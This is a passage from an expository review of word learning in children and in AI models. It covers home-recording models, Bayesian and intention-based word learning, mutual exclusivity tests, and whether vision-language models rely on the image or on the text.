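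The acceleration may occur because children's memory and attention improve, and because they recognise familiar words faster, which leaves more time to work out a new one. The pooled study of looking times by Frank and colleagues found only mixed support for the role of faster recognition. Frank thinks changes in the amount or order of the talk children hear are an unlikely cause, because parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's level and ordering the input by difficulty has not helped language models.

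Children may also use the words they know to learn others, as Siskind's algorithm did, but a network that averages the words in a sentence can do little of this.

### A model that kept pace with eight children

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that a model trained on home recordings had matched the growth of children's vocabularies. That would seem to contradict Frank's finding that only children speed up. The reports were about a study in *Science* from the First 1,000 Days project. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) had described an earlier version of the study in March.

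The project put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, from the child's birth to nearly age three. The researchers trained one model for each of eight children. They had 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech per child, far more than any head-camera collection has for one child. Because the original sound was noisy, they transcribed it and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in clear female voices.

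Each model then learned from this sound alone:

1. An encoder divided the speech into steps of 20 milliseconds and sorted the steps into 512 kinds of sound.
2. A second network, the decoder, learned to predict which sound would come next.
3. The model worked through the recordings day by day, in their original order.
4. At the end of each day, it heard a selection of earlier speech again, mostly from recent days. The researchers compare this replay to what the brain does during sleep.

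Every week, they tested the model on the following week's speech and counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted nearly all of its sound at least 15 times. A model can learn "dog" in this sense without linking the word to dogs, roughly as a person might learn a line from a song in a foreign language without understanding it.

By this standard, the models learned thousands of words. They also learned 37.5 of 39 English speech sounds on average. On a checklist of 649 words, each model's vocabulary growth followed its own child's closely, with an average timing error of 22 days. The age at which the children knew half the words ranged from about 12 to 22 months.

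The close match is less impressive than it sounds because Raviv and colleagues used each child's vocabulary to set up that child's model. They chose the number of updates per hour so that the model would have made about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words. If one child reaches 50 words after 1,500 hours of speech and another after 3,000, the second child's model gets half as many updates per hour, so it learns more slowly by design. The researchers also picked the amount of replay that best matched each child.

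A third setting controls when the decoder's learning rate rises. The rate starts low and follows an S-shaped curve, and the researchers placed the middle of the curve at the age when the child knew about half of the checklist. It is therefore not an independent prediction that a model reached half of its vocabulary at about the right age. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a Russian news report on the *Science* version, notes that models with the same settings learned at almost the same pace, although the children did not. Differences between homes seem to explain little of the differences between children, at least in this model.

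The same settings remove most of the apparent conflict with Frank. The researchers raised the decoder's learning rate as the model got older, which in Frank's terms made the drops bigger. They also increased the speech it heard from two hours a day in the early months to eight hours a day at 14 months. Frank's language models had no such schedule. The new model may show that a learner whose abilities mature can produce a child's growth curve, which is one of the explanations Frank proposes. It doesn't show that learning speeds up by itself in ordinary training on children's experience. A direct test would keep the learning rate constant and estimate κ for the resulting models.

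Raviv and colleagues also report that their model needs both dense recordings and replay. With a tenth of the daily speech, the model for a girl they call Coral learned none of the checklist words by 24 months, and with 30% it learned 80. A single exposure to each day's speech was not enough, but about 25 to 30 exposures worked well, close to the 20 passes that Frank and colleagues used.

Both results need caution, because less speech or less replay also means fewer updates, and the decoder's schedule depends on the number of updates. Unless the researchers adjusted the schedule, a model trained on a tenth of the speech might never have reached the stage at which the decoder starts learning properly. The comparison would then exaggerate how much speech a learner needs.

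CVCL learned some words from only 61 hours of recordings, but it worked from transcripts, while Coral's model had to find the words in the sound. The project also recorded video in every home. Raviv and colleagues plan to combine the video with the speech, which would let a model learn both what "dog" sounds like and what it refers to.

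## Working out what a speaker means and how far a word extends

Models trained on children's recordings learn from words and sights that occur together, but a child can also watch the speaker. If a parent looks at a dog while saying "dog", the child can rule out a nearby ball without waiting for a scene that lacks it. The child still has to work out how far the word extends, because it could apply only to Dalmatians, to all dogs or to all animals.

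### Following a speaker's eyes and hands

By 18 months, children use a speaker's gaze to decide what a new word names. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes experiments by the psychologist Dare Baldwin in which an adult looks into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!" while the child is watching a toy. The child follows the adult's gaze and takes "fep" to name the thing in the bucket.

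In 1993 Baldwin tested 19-month-old toddlers on a harder version of the task. Each child saw two closed containers, each with a new toy inside. The experimenter opened one and named the toy without showing it, then let the child play with the toy from the other container before handing over the named one. The children still learned the name for the right toy, even though they saw the other toy first after hearing the word. A network that pairs each utterance with frames from the next few seconds would probably have linked the name to the wrong toy.

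Researchers disagree about how children match a word to the object a speaker means. Children may work out what the speaker intends, or the speaker's gaze may just draw their attention to an object, which they then associate with the word. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*, argue that the second account fails for Baldwin's experiment with containers, because a hidden toy would have to be more noticeable than a visible one.

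Chen Yu, who ran the cross-situational experiments with Linda Smith, now uses head-mounted eye trackers to record where children and parents look. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, describes Yu's laboratory, an apartment with nearly 30 cameras in its walls and ceiling. Yu found early on that babies often can't see what their parents are pointing at. In a recent study of families reading picture books, toddlers' pointing reduced uncertainty about what words meant more than their parents' pointing did, and the toddlers learned words more efficiently when they led. Yu has also found that many children with autism, who tend to look at faces less, share attention with their parents by following their hands. A model trained on recordings could learn to use a parent's hands or gaze as clues, but it can't point at objects itself.

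What the speaker has just said is another clue. Fernald and her colleagues describe how utterances close in time are more likely to refer to the same thing. A child who knows that "look at the dog" was about the dog can guess that "isn't he fluffy?", said right after, is also about the dog.

### Inferring the object and the word together

A child who knew what speakers meant could easily learn their words, and a child who knew the words could usually tell what speakers meant. A beginner knows neither. Frank and colleagues built a model that infers both at once, on the following assumptions:

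1. The speaker chooses to talk about one or more of the objects in view, or about none of them.
2. The speaker has a dictionary that links some words to objects.
3. Each word in the utterance either names a chosen object or is there for some other reason, like "look" and "the".

The model receives only the words and the objects in view, and it searches for the dictionary *L* that is most probable given the recordings *C*:

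*P*(*L* | *C*) ∝ *P*(*C* | *L*) × *P*(*L*), with *P*(*L*) ∝ exp(−α|*L*|)

Here |*L*| is the number of entries in the dictionary, so a new entry has to make the recordings sufficiently more probable to be worth including. To calculate *P*(*C* | *L*), the model considers every choice the speaker could have made in each scene, treats them all as equally likely, and adds up the probabilities of the words under each. For a single word *w*, the probability is

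γ × (average of *P*_R(*w* | *o*) over the chosen objects *o*) + (1 − γ) × *P*_N(*w*)

where γ is the chance that a speaker uses a word to refer to something. If the dictionary lists *w* as a name for the object, *P*_R is 1 divided by the number of names the object has. Otherwise it is 0. *P*_N is the chance of saying *w* for another reason.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and *P*_N is 0.01 for every word. A parent says "dog" with a dog and a ball in view:

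| What the parent means | If "dog" names dogs | If "dog" has no entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dog | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| The dog and the ball | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| The ball | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Neither | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.770 | 0.020 |

The entry makes the utterance more than 38 times as probable. It also lets the model estimate what the parent meant, because the dog alone accounts for 0.505 of the 0.770, or 66%. An entry linking "dog" to balls would score the same in this scene. But if the parent next says "dog" with a dog and a cup in view, that entry scores only 0.020, while the right one scores 0.770 again.

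The researchers tested the model on two ten-minute videos of mothers and infants playing with toys and listed by hand the objects visible during each utterance. They compared the model with simpler methods, including one from machine translation that treats the objects as words in a foreign language.

| Method | Dictionary entries that were correct | Correct entries found | Guessed referents that were correct | True referents found |
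| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting co-occurrences | 6% | 26% | 27% | 81% |
| Translation method | 15% | 38% | 40% | 57% |
| Intention model | 67% | 47% | 83% | 45% |

The intention model made far fewer false links, probably because it could decide that a word didn't name any object, or that an utterance wasn't about anything in view. It still missed more than half of the correct entries, and its dictionary listed "laugh" as a name for a toy cow. The test was also small, with only twenty minutes of play, and people had already identified the objects the model received.

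Gaze fits easily into this model as evidence about the speaker's choice. When the researchers simulated Baldwin's containers, they told the model which toy the speaker meant, and it learned the right name. The simulation shows how a learner could use a speaker's intention, but the model did not have to infer that intention from the speaker's gaze. An earlier paper by Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, includes an extension that learns which social cues are relevant.

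### How many things are "feps"?

The intention model assumes that words name kinds at the level of "dog" or "ball". Xu and Tenenbaum asked how a learner could find the right level. Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, and seeing more Dalmatians called feps can't rule out any of these meanings.

Xu and Tenenbaum solve this by comparing how likely the examples would be under each meaning. If a word covers *K* things and speakers pick examples at random, the chance of any particular example is 1/*K*, and the chance of *n* particular examples is (1/*K*)ⁿ. Each example that fits both a smaller and a larger category therefore makes the smaller one more probable relative to the larger. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. The learner multiplies the chance of the examples under each meaning by a prior weight for how plausible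 that meaning was before any examples.

The sizes and weights in the table below are invented. "Dog" has a high weight because people tend to name things at that level. After one Dalmatian, the three meanings score 1/10, 20/100 and 1/1,000, so "dog" has 0.2 out of a total of 0.301, or 66%. After three Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" scores 1/1,000 and "dog" only 20/1,000,000.

| Meaning of "fep" | Size | Prior weight | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After a Dalmatian, a poodle and a Labrador |
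| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalmatian | 10 | 1 | 33% | 98% | 0% |
| Dog | 100 | 20 | 66% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| Animal | 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of the meanings that include poodles. The total is 67% after one Dalmatian example and 2% after three. It falls because, if "fep" meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

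A learner like Siskind's, which only rules meanings out, can't make this inference because the extra Dalmatians don't contradict any remaining meaning. Correlation within the examples doesn't help either, since every fep so far has been both a Dalmatian and a dog. A contrastive network could narrow the meaning if it also saw poodles when nobody said "fep". But it would also count a frame showing a dog against "animal" whenever the parent said "dog" instead, which makes overlapping words harder to learn.

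The learner needs the prior weights to apply a word to new objects. If it considered every possible set of objects equally plausible, the best meaning would always be the set containing only the examples it had seen.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested their prediction with 22 adults, who helped a puppet called Mr Frog find "the other feps" among 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the adults chose 76% of the things that matched it only at the middle level, such as other breeds of dog. After three examples, such as three Dalmatians, they chose 16%. In a version with 36 children aged three and four, the figures were 40% and 6%. The children who saw a single object heard its name three times, so the difference came from the number of objects, not how often they heard the word.

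Children also extended the word to more things when the examples varied more. After seeing three different kinds of animal, or the equivalent, they accepted 62% of the other animals. After one example, they preferred the middle level less strongly than adults did, which suggests that adults may have learned that preference from experience with words. If so, the weight of 20 on "dog" would be too high for a small child.

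### Does the coincidence depend on seeing the examples together?

In *Learning Words*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that ordinary memory and comparison explained the result. When three Dalmatians appear side by side, their shared spots are easy to notice and remember, so people may look for spots when choosing more feps. Children seldom see three Dalmatians together, so the researchers also showed adults the examples one at a time.

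When adults saw all the examples together, the effect replicated, and they chose 48% of the middle-level matches after one example and 11% after three. When they saw one example at a time, the effect reversed, and they chose 31% after one and 53% after three. Showing six examples did not restore the effect, although the size principle predicts that it would be stronger with six than with three.

But Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the examples, showing people the sets of three Dalmatians before the single Dalmatian in the one-at-a-time experiments. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, varied timing and order separately in 12 experiments with 50 adults each. When the single example came first, the effect was large (1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations) whether or not the three examples appeared together. When the three examples came first, the effect disappeared or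 reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three Dalmatians treats the next one as a fourth example, and so keeps the meaning narrow.

Spencer and colleagues' supplementary data support the same conclusion. In two experiments they showed the three examples together but before the single one, and the gap shrank to 25% versus 17% in one experiment and 16% versus 11% in the other. Order explains less well why the effect reverses. Lewis and Frank only speculate that seeing examples one at a time made people less certain. They also found that giving the single example a different name made no difference, which is odd if people were tracking feps.

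*Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015), a study of 511 people recruited online, also found the effect with both sequential and simultaneous presentation. The effect appeared even when the three examples were identical. This result fits the size principle slightly less well if people thought they were seeing one dog three times, because repeated views of the same dog are not new samples.

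In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues simulated how memories of objects interact when the objects appear close together. Their model fitted Spencer and colleagues' three main experiments better than a Bayesian model did. Since timing and order changed together in those experiments, a better fit can't show which of the two mattered. Lewis and Frank's results make order the more likely cause, at least in adults. Memory must matter more when a child sees the second Dalmatian a week after the first, and Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that children may forget examples spread out over time.

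### Whole objects, shapes and one name per thing

Children find some possible meanings more plausible than others. Three-year-olds, for example, take a new word to name a whole object rather than a noticeable part of it, which in practice rules out Quine's dog parts. This preference need not be innate. Aslin and Wang (2021) describe a hypothesis that words for properties are rarer in speech than names for objects, so a child could learn to expect object names. Designers sometimes supply the preference to machines, as with BabyMind, which received ready-made object regions.

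Two-year-olds extend a new name to objects of the same shape more than to objects of the same colour, texture or size. Neural networks don't reliably share this shape bias. According to the review in *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), image classifiers trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape, and later research found that the balance between the two varies with a network's design and training. Some vision-language models developed a shape bias without anyone building it in.

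The third preference is mutual exclusivity, the tendency to assume that a new word names something that has no name yet. A child who knows the word "dog" and sees a dog and a whisk will usually choose the whisk when asked to "find the dax". The bias appears at about 17 months and grows with vocabulary. It is weaker in bilingual children, who often hear two names for one thing.

The intention model makes the same choice without a special rule. If the dictionary had both "dog" and "dax" as names for dogs, each would have only half the chance of coming up when someone talked about a dog. With the numbers used above, each earlier use of "dog" would become about half as probable, and ten of them would make the two-name dictionary about 800 times less probable than one that keeps "dax" for the whisk. Several of the simpler statistical methods also made the right choice, and Frank and colleagues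 conclude that children may not need a special principle to make it. Because the preference is probabilistic, enough evidence can overcome it, as it must for a child to learn that a dog is also an animal.

### Testing networks for mutual exclusivity

Networks that learn written words are hard to test for the mutual exclusivity bias. A word that never occurred in training has a random embedding, so the test compares a trained embedding with a random one. Earlier researchers worked around this by including the supposedly new things in training. *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (Nortje, Oneață and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using spoken words, because a speech encoder can produce a meaningful embedding for any sound.

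One model was trained on recordings and photographs of 13 kinds of things, including dogs. In each of 1,000 trials, it was then given a recording of an unfamiliar word, such as "guitar", and had to choose between a picture of a guitar and a picture of something familiar, such as a dog. Neither the word nor any picture of a guitar had appeared in training, even as a mismatched pair.

| What the model had learned beforehand | Choosing between familiar things | Choosing the new thing for a new word |
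| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.9% | 57.3% |
| Speech only | 75.8% | 55.9% |
| Vision only | 85.9% | 59.3% |
| Speech and vision | 83.2% | 60.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the bias is real but weak. Nortje and colleagues trace it to the embeddings, in which familiar and new things lie in separate regions. This might help because training pushes a picture of a dog away from "clock", "horse" and every other wrong word, so a new word that sounds nothing like "dog" will probably match the dog poorly too.

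In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025), Oneață and colleagues trained similar models on two languages and found a weaker bias, as in bilingual children. Using their 2025 test MEBench, Thai and colleagues found only a weak bias in leading vision-language models of the time.

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, tested whether the bias could develop from text alone. He trained 45 small language models on about four million words of American parents' speech to children. The models came in three sizes, from 2.9 million to 33.5 million parameters, and made five, ten or 20 passes through the text, with five models for each combination of size and number of passes.

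The test measured how likely each model was to complete a text with "dog":

- **Without a label:** "there is a dog and a cat. this is a …"
- **With a label:** "there is a dog and a cat. that is a dog. this is a …"

A model with a bias toward giving each thing its own name should assign "dog" a lower probability in the second text, because the dog already has its name. In every combination of size and training, the models instead assigned the same noun a higher probability on 85% to 100% of trials. On average, the label made the noun 1.8 to 4.4 times more likely. More repetitions generally strengthened the effect.

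The better a model predicted children's language, the less it repeated the noun, but the effect never reversed. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, ranged from 57.8 for the worst group to 15.2 for the best. Cacioli extended the trend and estimated that the effect would reach zero only at a perplexity of about 5.7, which he thinks would require something closer to memorising the text.

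The parents' speech explains the direction of the result. After a parent uses one of the nine nouns tested, the same noun appears again within three sentences 36% of the time on average. Only 524 of nearly 894,000 sentences contain two of the nouns, and most of those contain phrases such as "kitty cat". The models therefore had far more evidence of parents repeating names than of parents contrasting them. The effect was weakest for "dog" and "cat", possibly because parents also say "puppy" and "kitty".

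A second test used made-up words in texts such as "there is a dog and a dax. the wug is the …". A model that preferred a made-up word to "dog" might seem to show mutual exclusivity. The models preferred a made-up word on an average of 2.7 of the eight items, but on 6.0 when Cacioli removed the dog from the text. They were responding to the similarity between the made-up words' embeddings, which a researcher without this control could have mistaken for reasoning about names.

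Cacioli suggests that a learner may need things to attach words to before it can develop mutual exclusivity. This fits the intention model, where the preference comes from comparing objects as possible referents. But in his main test, unlike the children's, both nouns are familiar and "dog" is a sensible guess about what a parent will say next. He also didn't train the same network with and without pictures, which would be the direct comparison, and his largest model is tiny by current standards.

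### Learning a word from one or two uses

Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett first studied fast mapping in 1978. They had an adult point children towards a blue tray and an olive-green one and ask for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and about half remembered the link five weeks later. Choosing the right tray and remembering the word are separate abilities, so a test of one can miss a failure at the other.

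Ordinary network training is poorly suited to learning a word from a single example, because it adjusts each embedding slightly over many examples. In 2020 Felix Hill and colleagues at DeepMind gave a simulated agent an external memory that stored what it saw together with the words it heard. After seeing an object once and hearing "This is a dax", the agent could follow instructions such as "Put the dax on the bed". The names changed between rounds of training, so the agent could not rely on fixed names and had to learn how to use its memory.

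Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to text in 2025. They replaced a word with a placeholder, showed a language model a few sentences containing the placeholder, and trained the model to write another sentence using it. After training on many words, the model could do the same with new ones. Models trained this way on about as much speech as a child hears learned new words about as well as a language model trained on far more text.

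Large vision-language models can learn an object's name from a single captioned picture in their input, without special training. Tür and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 objects and made-up names. A third of the objects were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich". Another third were mixtures, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and the rest resembled nothing real. Each model saw the named object among four other captioned pictures and then had to name an altered version of it.

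All five models used the made-up names most for the completely new objects and least for the familiar ones. GPT-4o Mini was particularly likely to go back to the ordinary name. This resembles mutual exclusivity, but it is unhelpful here because the user has said what to call the chair.

The researchers then altered the objects in up to 20 steps, for instance by bending their shape, adding parts or changing their texture. The models and 30 people rated whether the original and the altered version could share the made-up name. Both gave lower ratings when the shape had changed than when the texture had, but the models kept accepting the name for objects that people rejected. This looks like Andrea calling a giraffe "dog", although the models could have given the same ratings if they tended to agree with the question. They are several generations old, so current models may do better.

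A model retains a name learned this way only while the picture and caption remain in its input, because its weights do not change. It has therefore passed the test the children took with the trays, but not the one they took five weeks later.

### When pointing doesn't help

Parents can point at a dog but not at thinking, and an action such as falling is often over before anyone names it. Medina and colleagues give "Be nice to your little brother" as an example of talk about something a child can't see.

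Social cues can still help with some verbs. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a 1994 study by Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton, in which an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one thing and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" Children took "glipping" to mean the second action, because the first had evidently been a mistake.

But even a clearly visible action may not settle what a verb means. In 1990 the psychologist Lila Gleitman pointed out that some pairs of verbs describe the same events from different points of view. Whenever a dog chases a cat, the cat flees the dog, so a learner can't tell from any number of such scenes whether a new verb means "chase" or "flee". Knowing that the speaker is looking at both animals doesn't help.

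The structure of a sentence can show which meaning a new verb has when the scene fits more than one. If a parent watching a dog chase a cat says "the dog is blicking the cat", the verb probably means "chase", and if the parent says "the cat is blicking the dog", it probably means "flee". Gleitman argued that children use sentence structure in this way, an idea now known as syntactic bootstrapping. Structure also gives clues to verbs for things that can't be seen, such as thinking. In "Mummy blicks that the dog is hungry", a whole statement follows the verb, as it does after "think" and "know" but not after "chase" or "eat".

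Sentence structure alone can't show what a verb means, because "the dog is blicking the cat" could describe licking or biting as well as chasing. The child also has to use the scene and must already know the words "dog" and "cat", which may be one reason nouns make up so much of children's early vocabularies. A network that averages the embeddings in an utterance can't use word order, because "the dog is blicking the cat" and "the cat is blicking the dog" contain the same words and so have the same average. Vong and Lake's transformers could take word order into account, but their tests covered nouns, for which it matters least.

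## Learning from captioned images and checking that the image is used

Most widely used vision-language models learned "dog" from photographs on the web and the text beside them. They have a far larger vocabulary than a model trained on one child's recordings, and they can answer questions about a picture in full sentences. But they are also trained on so much text that they can often guess an answer without the picture. If someone shows a model a photograph of a dog and asks how many legs it has, the answer "four" may come from the photograph or from the training text. Researchers have several ways to find out which.

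### Matching pictures to captions

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It uses a contrastive loss, as CVCL does, but OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text, about 240 times as many pairs as Frank and colleagues had from 48 children. The recipe has three steps:

1. Collect pictures from the web together with their captions.
2. Train a picture encoder and a text encoder together with that loss.
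3. To identify a new picture, write a sentence for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf", and choose the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

The last step lets a user add a category by typing its name, whereas earlier image classifiers could only choose among categories that people had labelled in advance. But CLIP only scores how well a sentence fits a picture, so it can't write an answer to a question.

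### Connecting pictures to a language model

LLaVA, which came out in 2023, solved this problem by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that could already write. Lin and colleagues describe its recipe as the standard one:

1. A ready-trained vision encoder, often CLIP's, divides the picture into patches and produces an embedding for each.
2. A small network called a connector converts each patch embedding into the kind of embedding that the language model uses for words.
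3. The language model takes in the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence.
4. The language model produces an answer word by word. Training adjusts the connector, and usually the language model too, to make the right words more probable.

The connector can be very simple. With two layers, it turns a patch embedding **v**ᵢ into

**h**ᵢ = *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁ **v**ᵢ)

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are grids of numbers that the network learns, and *f* is a fixed function that keeps the two layers from collapsing into one. The loss is the same as for a text-only model, except that the picture comes before the words:

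*L* = −Σₜ log *P*(*w*ₜ | **h**₁ … **h**ₙ, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁)

The picture lowers this loss only when it helps to predict a word that the earlier words leave uncertain. Suppose a caption begins "a photo of a", and the language model gives "dog" a probability of 2% from those words alone. The loss for "dog" is 3.9, and a model that recognises the dog in the picture can remove nearly all of it. After "the ripe banana is", the model may give "yellow" a probability of 90% without any picture. The picture can then lower the loss by at most 0.1, so training does little to connect the word with the colour in the picture.

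Newer systems often train on pictures and text together instead of adding vision at the end. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes joint training on about 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text or image that a model processes. The vision encoder, the part that handles only images, can still be tiny. According to its model description, *Kimi K3*, a later model in the series, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the 401 million in its vision encoder. These counts don't measure how much the model depends on pictures, because the rest of the network also processes the encoder's output.

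### How a caption differs from what a parent says

A parent can say "oh, he's tired" about a dog on a sofa without naming either, because the child can see them. A caption such as "a brown dog asleep on a sofa" names both and would fit few other pictures. This difference is why captions scored much higher than BabyView on Lin and colleagues' alignment measure, and it is probably the main reason their models learned more from captions.

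People seldom write in a caption that a dog has four legs, because readers assume it. They also tend to photograph things from a good angle, so a model trained on their pictures gets little practice with half-hidden objects in cluttered rooms. In May 2026 Lin and colleagues cited WearVQA, a test with questions about what the wearer of a device sees. Models answered between 24% and 52% of the questions correctly.

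### Taking the picture away or changing it

The simplest check is to remove the picture and ask the question again. *BabyVision* cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that models could score 42.9% without the pictures on MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions about images. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but models probably worked out others from the wording or from general knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro has scored 92.8% on MMMU with the pictures, but without its score when they are removed, it's hard to say how much of that result depends on vision.

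Testers can also blur the picture in steps. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a study that did this with three models and twelve sets of questions. A large share of the answers stayed the same even when the blurring hid the picture completely.

If a model answers a question correctly when given a blank picture, the question alone is enough to produce the answer. The model may still use the picture when it has one. Researchers can test this by swapping the picture for another and checking whether the answer changes. The two pictures should differ only in what the question asks about, because otherwise the model might be responding to the background.

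Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, built a careful version of this test. They trained small models from scratch on photographs and conversations about them. For the test, they had an image generator repaint the region containing the named object and leave the rest of the photograph alone. They then measured how strongly each model expected the object's name with the original and with the repainted picture. Their measure, the grounding information gain, is

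*G* = average of log [*P*(word | right object) / *P*(word | wrong object)]

If a model gives "dog" a probability of 8% with the dog in the picture and 2% with the dog painted over, the gain is log(8/2), or about 1.4. A model that ignored the picture would have a gain of 0. The average gain rose steadily during training, so these models learned to use the object in the picture when predicting its name.

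### The same words in a different order

A model may use a picture only to identify the things in it. To check whether it also identifies who is doing what, testers use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, such as "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog".

A strict version of the test has two pictures and two sentences, and the model scores all four possible pairings. It gets a point only if it matches each picture to the right sentence and each sentence to the right picture, which requires the two correct pairings to have the two highest scores. There are six ways to choose the top two, so random scores earn the point one time in six. *BabyVLM* (2025) introduced simpler tests of how well models trained on children's recordings combine words. One has 967 pairs of short phrases and is inspired by the stage at which toddlers start putting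 two words together.

Training a model to match images with captions does little to teach it word order. If an image shows a dog chasing a cat and the other captions in the batch are about a beach, a birthday cake and a bus, the words "dog" and "cat" are enough to identify the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also happened to include a caption about a cat chasing a dog. Adding such captions on purpose would make word order useful for the task.

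Pairs of pictures can reveal weaknesses in the vision encoder, such as discarded details that a connector can't restore. *BabyVision* cites a 2024 finding by Tong and colleagues that models failed to distinguish images with clear visible differences. Xie and Alanwar explain that CLIP could not tell these images apart, and that models built on CLIP then answered basic questions about them wrongly.

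Newer models do fairly well at matching sentences to pictures. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence and four pictures to choose from. The pictures need not form minimal pairs. With a basic prompt, a model with 0.8 billion parameters chose correctly 36.4% of the time and one with 2 billion 51.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models generally did better still.

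### A purple banana

Asking a model how many legs a dog has in an ordinary photograph doesn't show whether it uses the image, because it could answer "four" from general knowledge. If a tester edits the photograph to add a fifth leg, the model needs the image to answer correctly, because general knowledge still suggests four.

Xie and Alanwar ran a test of this kind with colours. They recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana made purple and a stop sign made green, and asked six open vision-language models for the colour of the thing inside a marked box. One version of the question named the thing, for example as a banana, and the other called it only an object. The picture was the same both times, so any difference in the answers came from the name.

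On clear pictures, the models gave the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. For things with no usual colour, naming the object either made no difference or made the right answer more likely. The models therefore mostly used the picture, but the word "banana" made them slightly more likely to answer yellow.

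The researchers then reduced the colour in the photographs in steps. In five of the six models, the noun's influence on the answer grew relative to the picture's. Naming the object removed 6% to 12% of the probability of the right answer on clear pictures and 10% to 36% at the fourth step. A person looking at a banana in dim light would probably also rely more on knowing what bananas look like.

### How much weight the picture should get

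There is a standard way to calculate how far to rely on each of two sources that disagree, and psychologists use it to study how people combine their senses. If estimates from the image have a typical error of σ(image) and estimates from the text have a typical error of σ(text), the best weight for the image is

*w* = (1/σ(image)²) / (1/σ(image)² + 1/σ(text)²)

and the text gets the rest. Suppose the errors are 0.1 for the image and 0.2 for the text. The image should then get a weight of 0.8. If the image puts a marker at 0.40 and the text puts it at 0.50, the best answer is 0.42. A model that answers 0.47 has given the image a weight of only 0.3.

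Xie and Alanwar gave the same six models a picture of a marker on a ruled line and a sentence stating its position as a range. They made the picture less reliable by widening the marker and adding noise, and the sentence less reliable by widening the range. They used six levels of reliability for each, which gave 36 combinations. On the conflict trials, the marker's position in the picture differed from the middle of the stated range by 0.05 or 0.10.

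To find the best weights for each model, they measured its errors with each source alone. They then plotted the weights each model used against the best ones. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts its weights as much as it should, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust them at all.

The formula above treats the middle of the stated range as the most likely position. But every position in the range fits "between 0.4 and 0.6" equally well, so a better calculation uses the picture to choose among them. The table gives the slopes for both calculations.

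| Model | Slope, middle of range favoured | Slope, whole range equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models shifted weight between the image and the text in the right direction, but by the better calculation none shifted it far enough. They also often copied the text, giving exactly the middle of the stated range in 39% to 78% of their answers. So a model with an average weight of 0.3 on the image may have copied the text seven times out of ten and read the image the other three, without ever combining the two.

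The picture also has to be easy to read. When the researchers removed the ruler, five of the models gave the image an average weight of 0.07 or less, while the best weights were between 0.02 and 0.20. With a clear picture and an exact sentence, the largest model instead gave the image too much weight, at 0.70.

Following the text isn't always a fault, since a user who states a position may well know it, but in the main experiment the models were told to combine the two sources. All six are fairly small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so their slopes may be a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

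Models that process speech can make a similar mistake. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words contradict the voice. For example, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models chose the answer that matched the voice on only 6% to 31% of the clips, and they chose the answer that matched the words 64% of the time. In some cases the information about the voice was still present inside the model, but the model answered according to the words.

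Xie and Alanwar suggest that networks rely on whichever source best predicts the answers in their training data. That source is often the text in questions about pictures, but in robot training data it is often the scene, so robots may ignore their instructions. The ruler experiment complicates this explanation because the models also adjusted somewhat for how reliable each source was at that moment.

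### How a network carries the scene to the word

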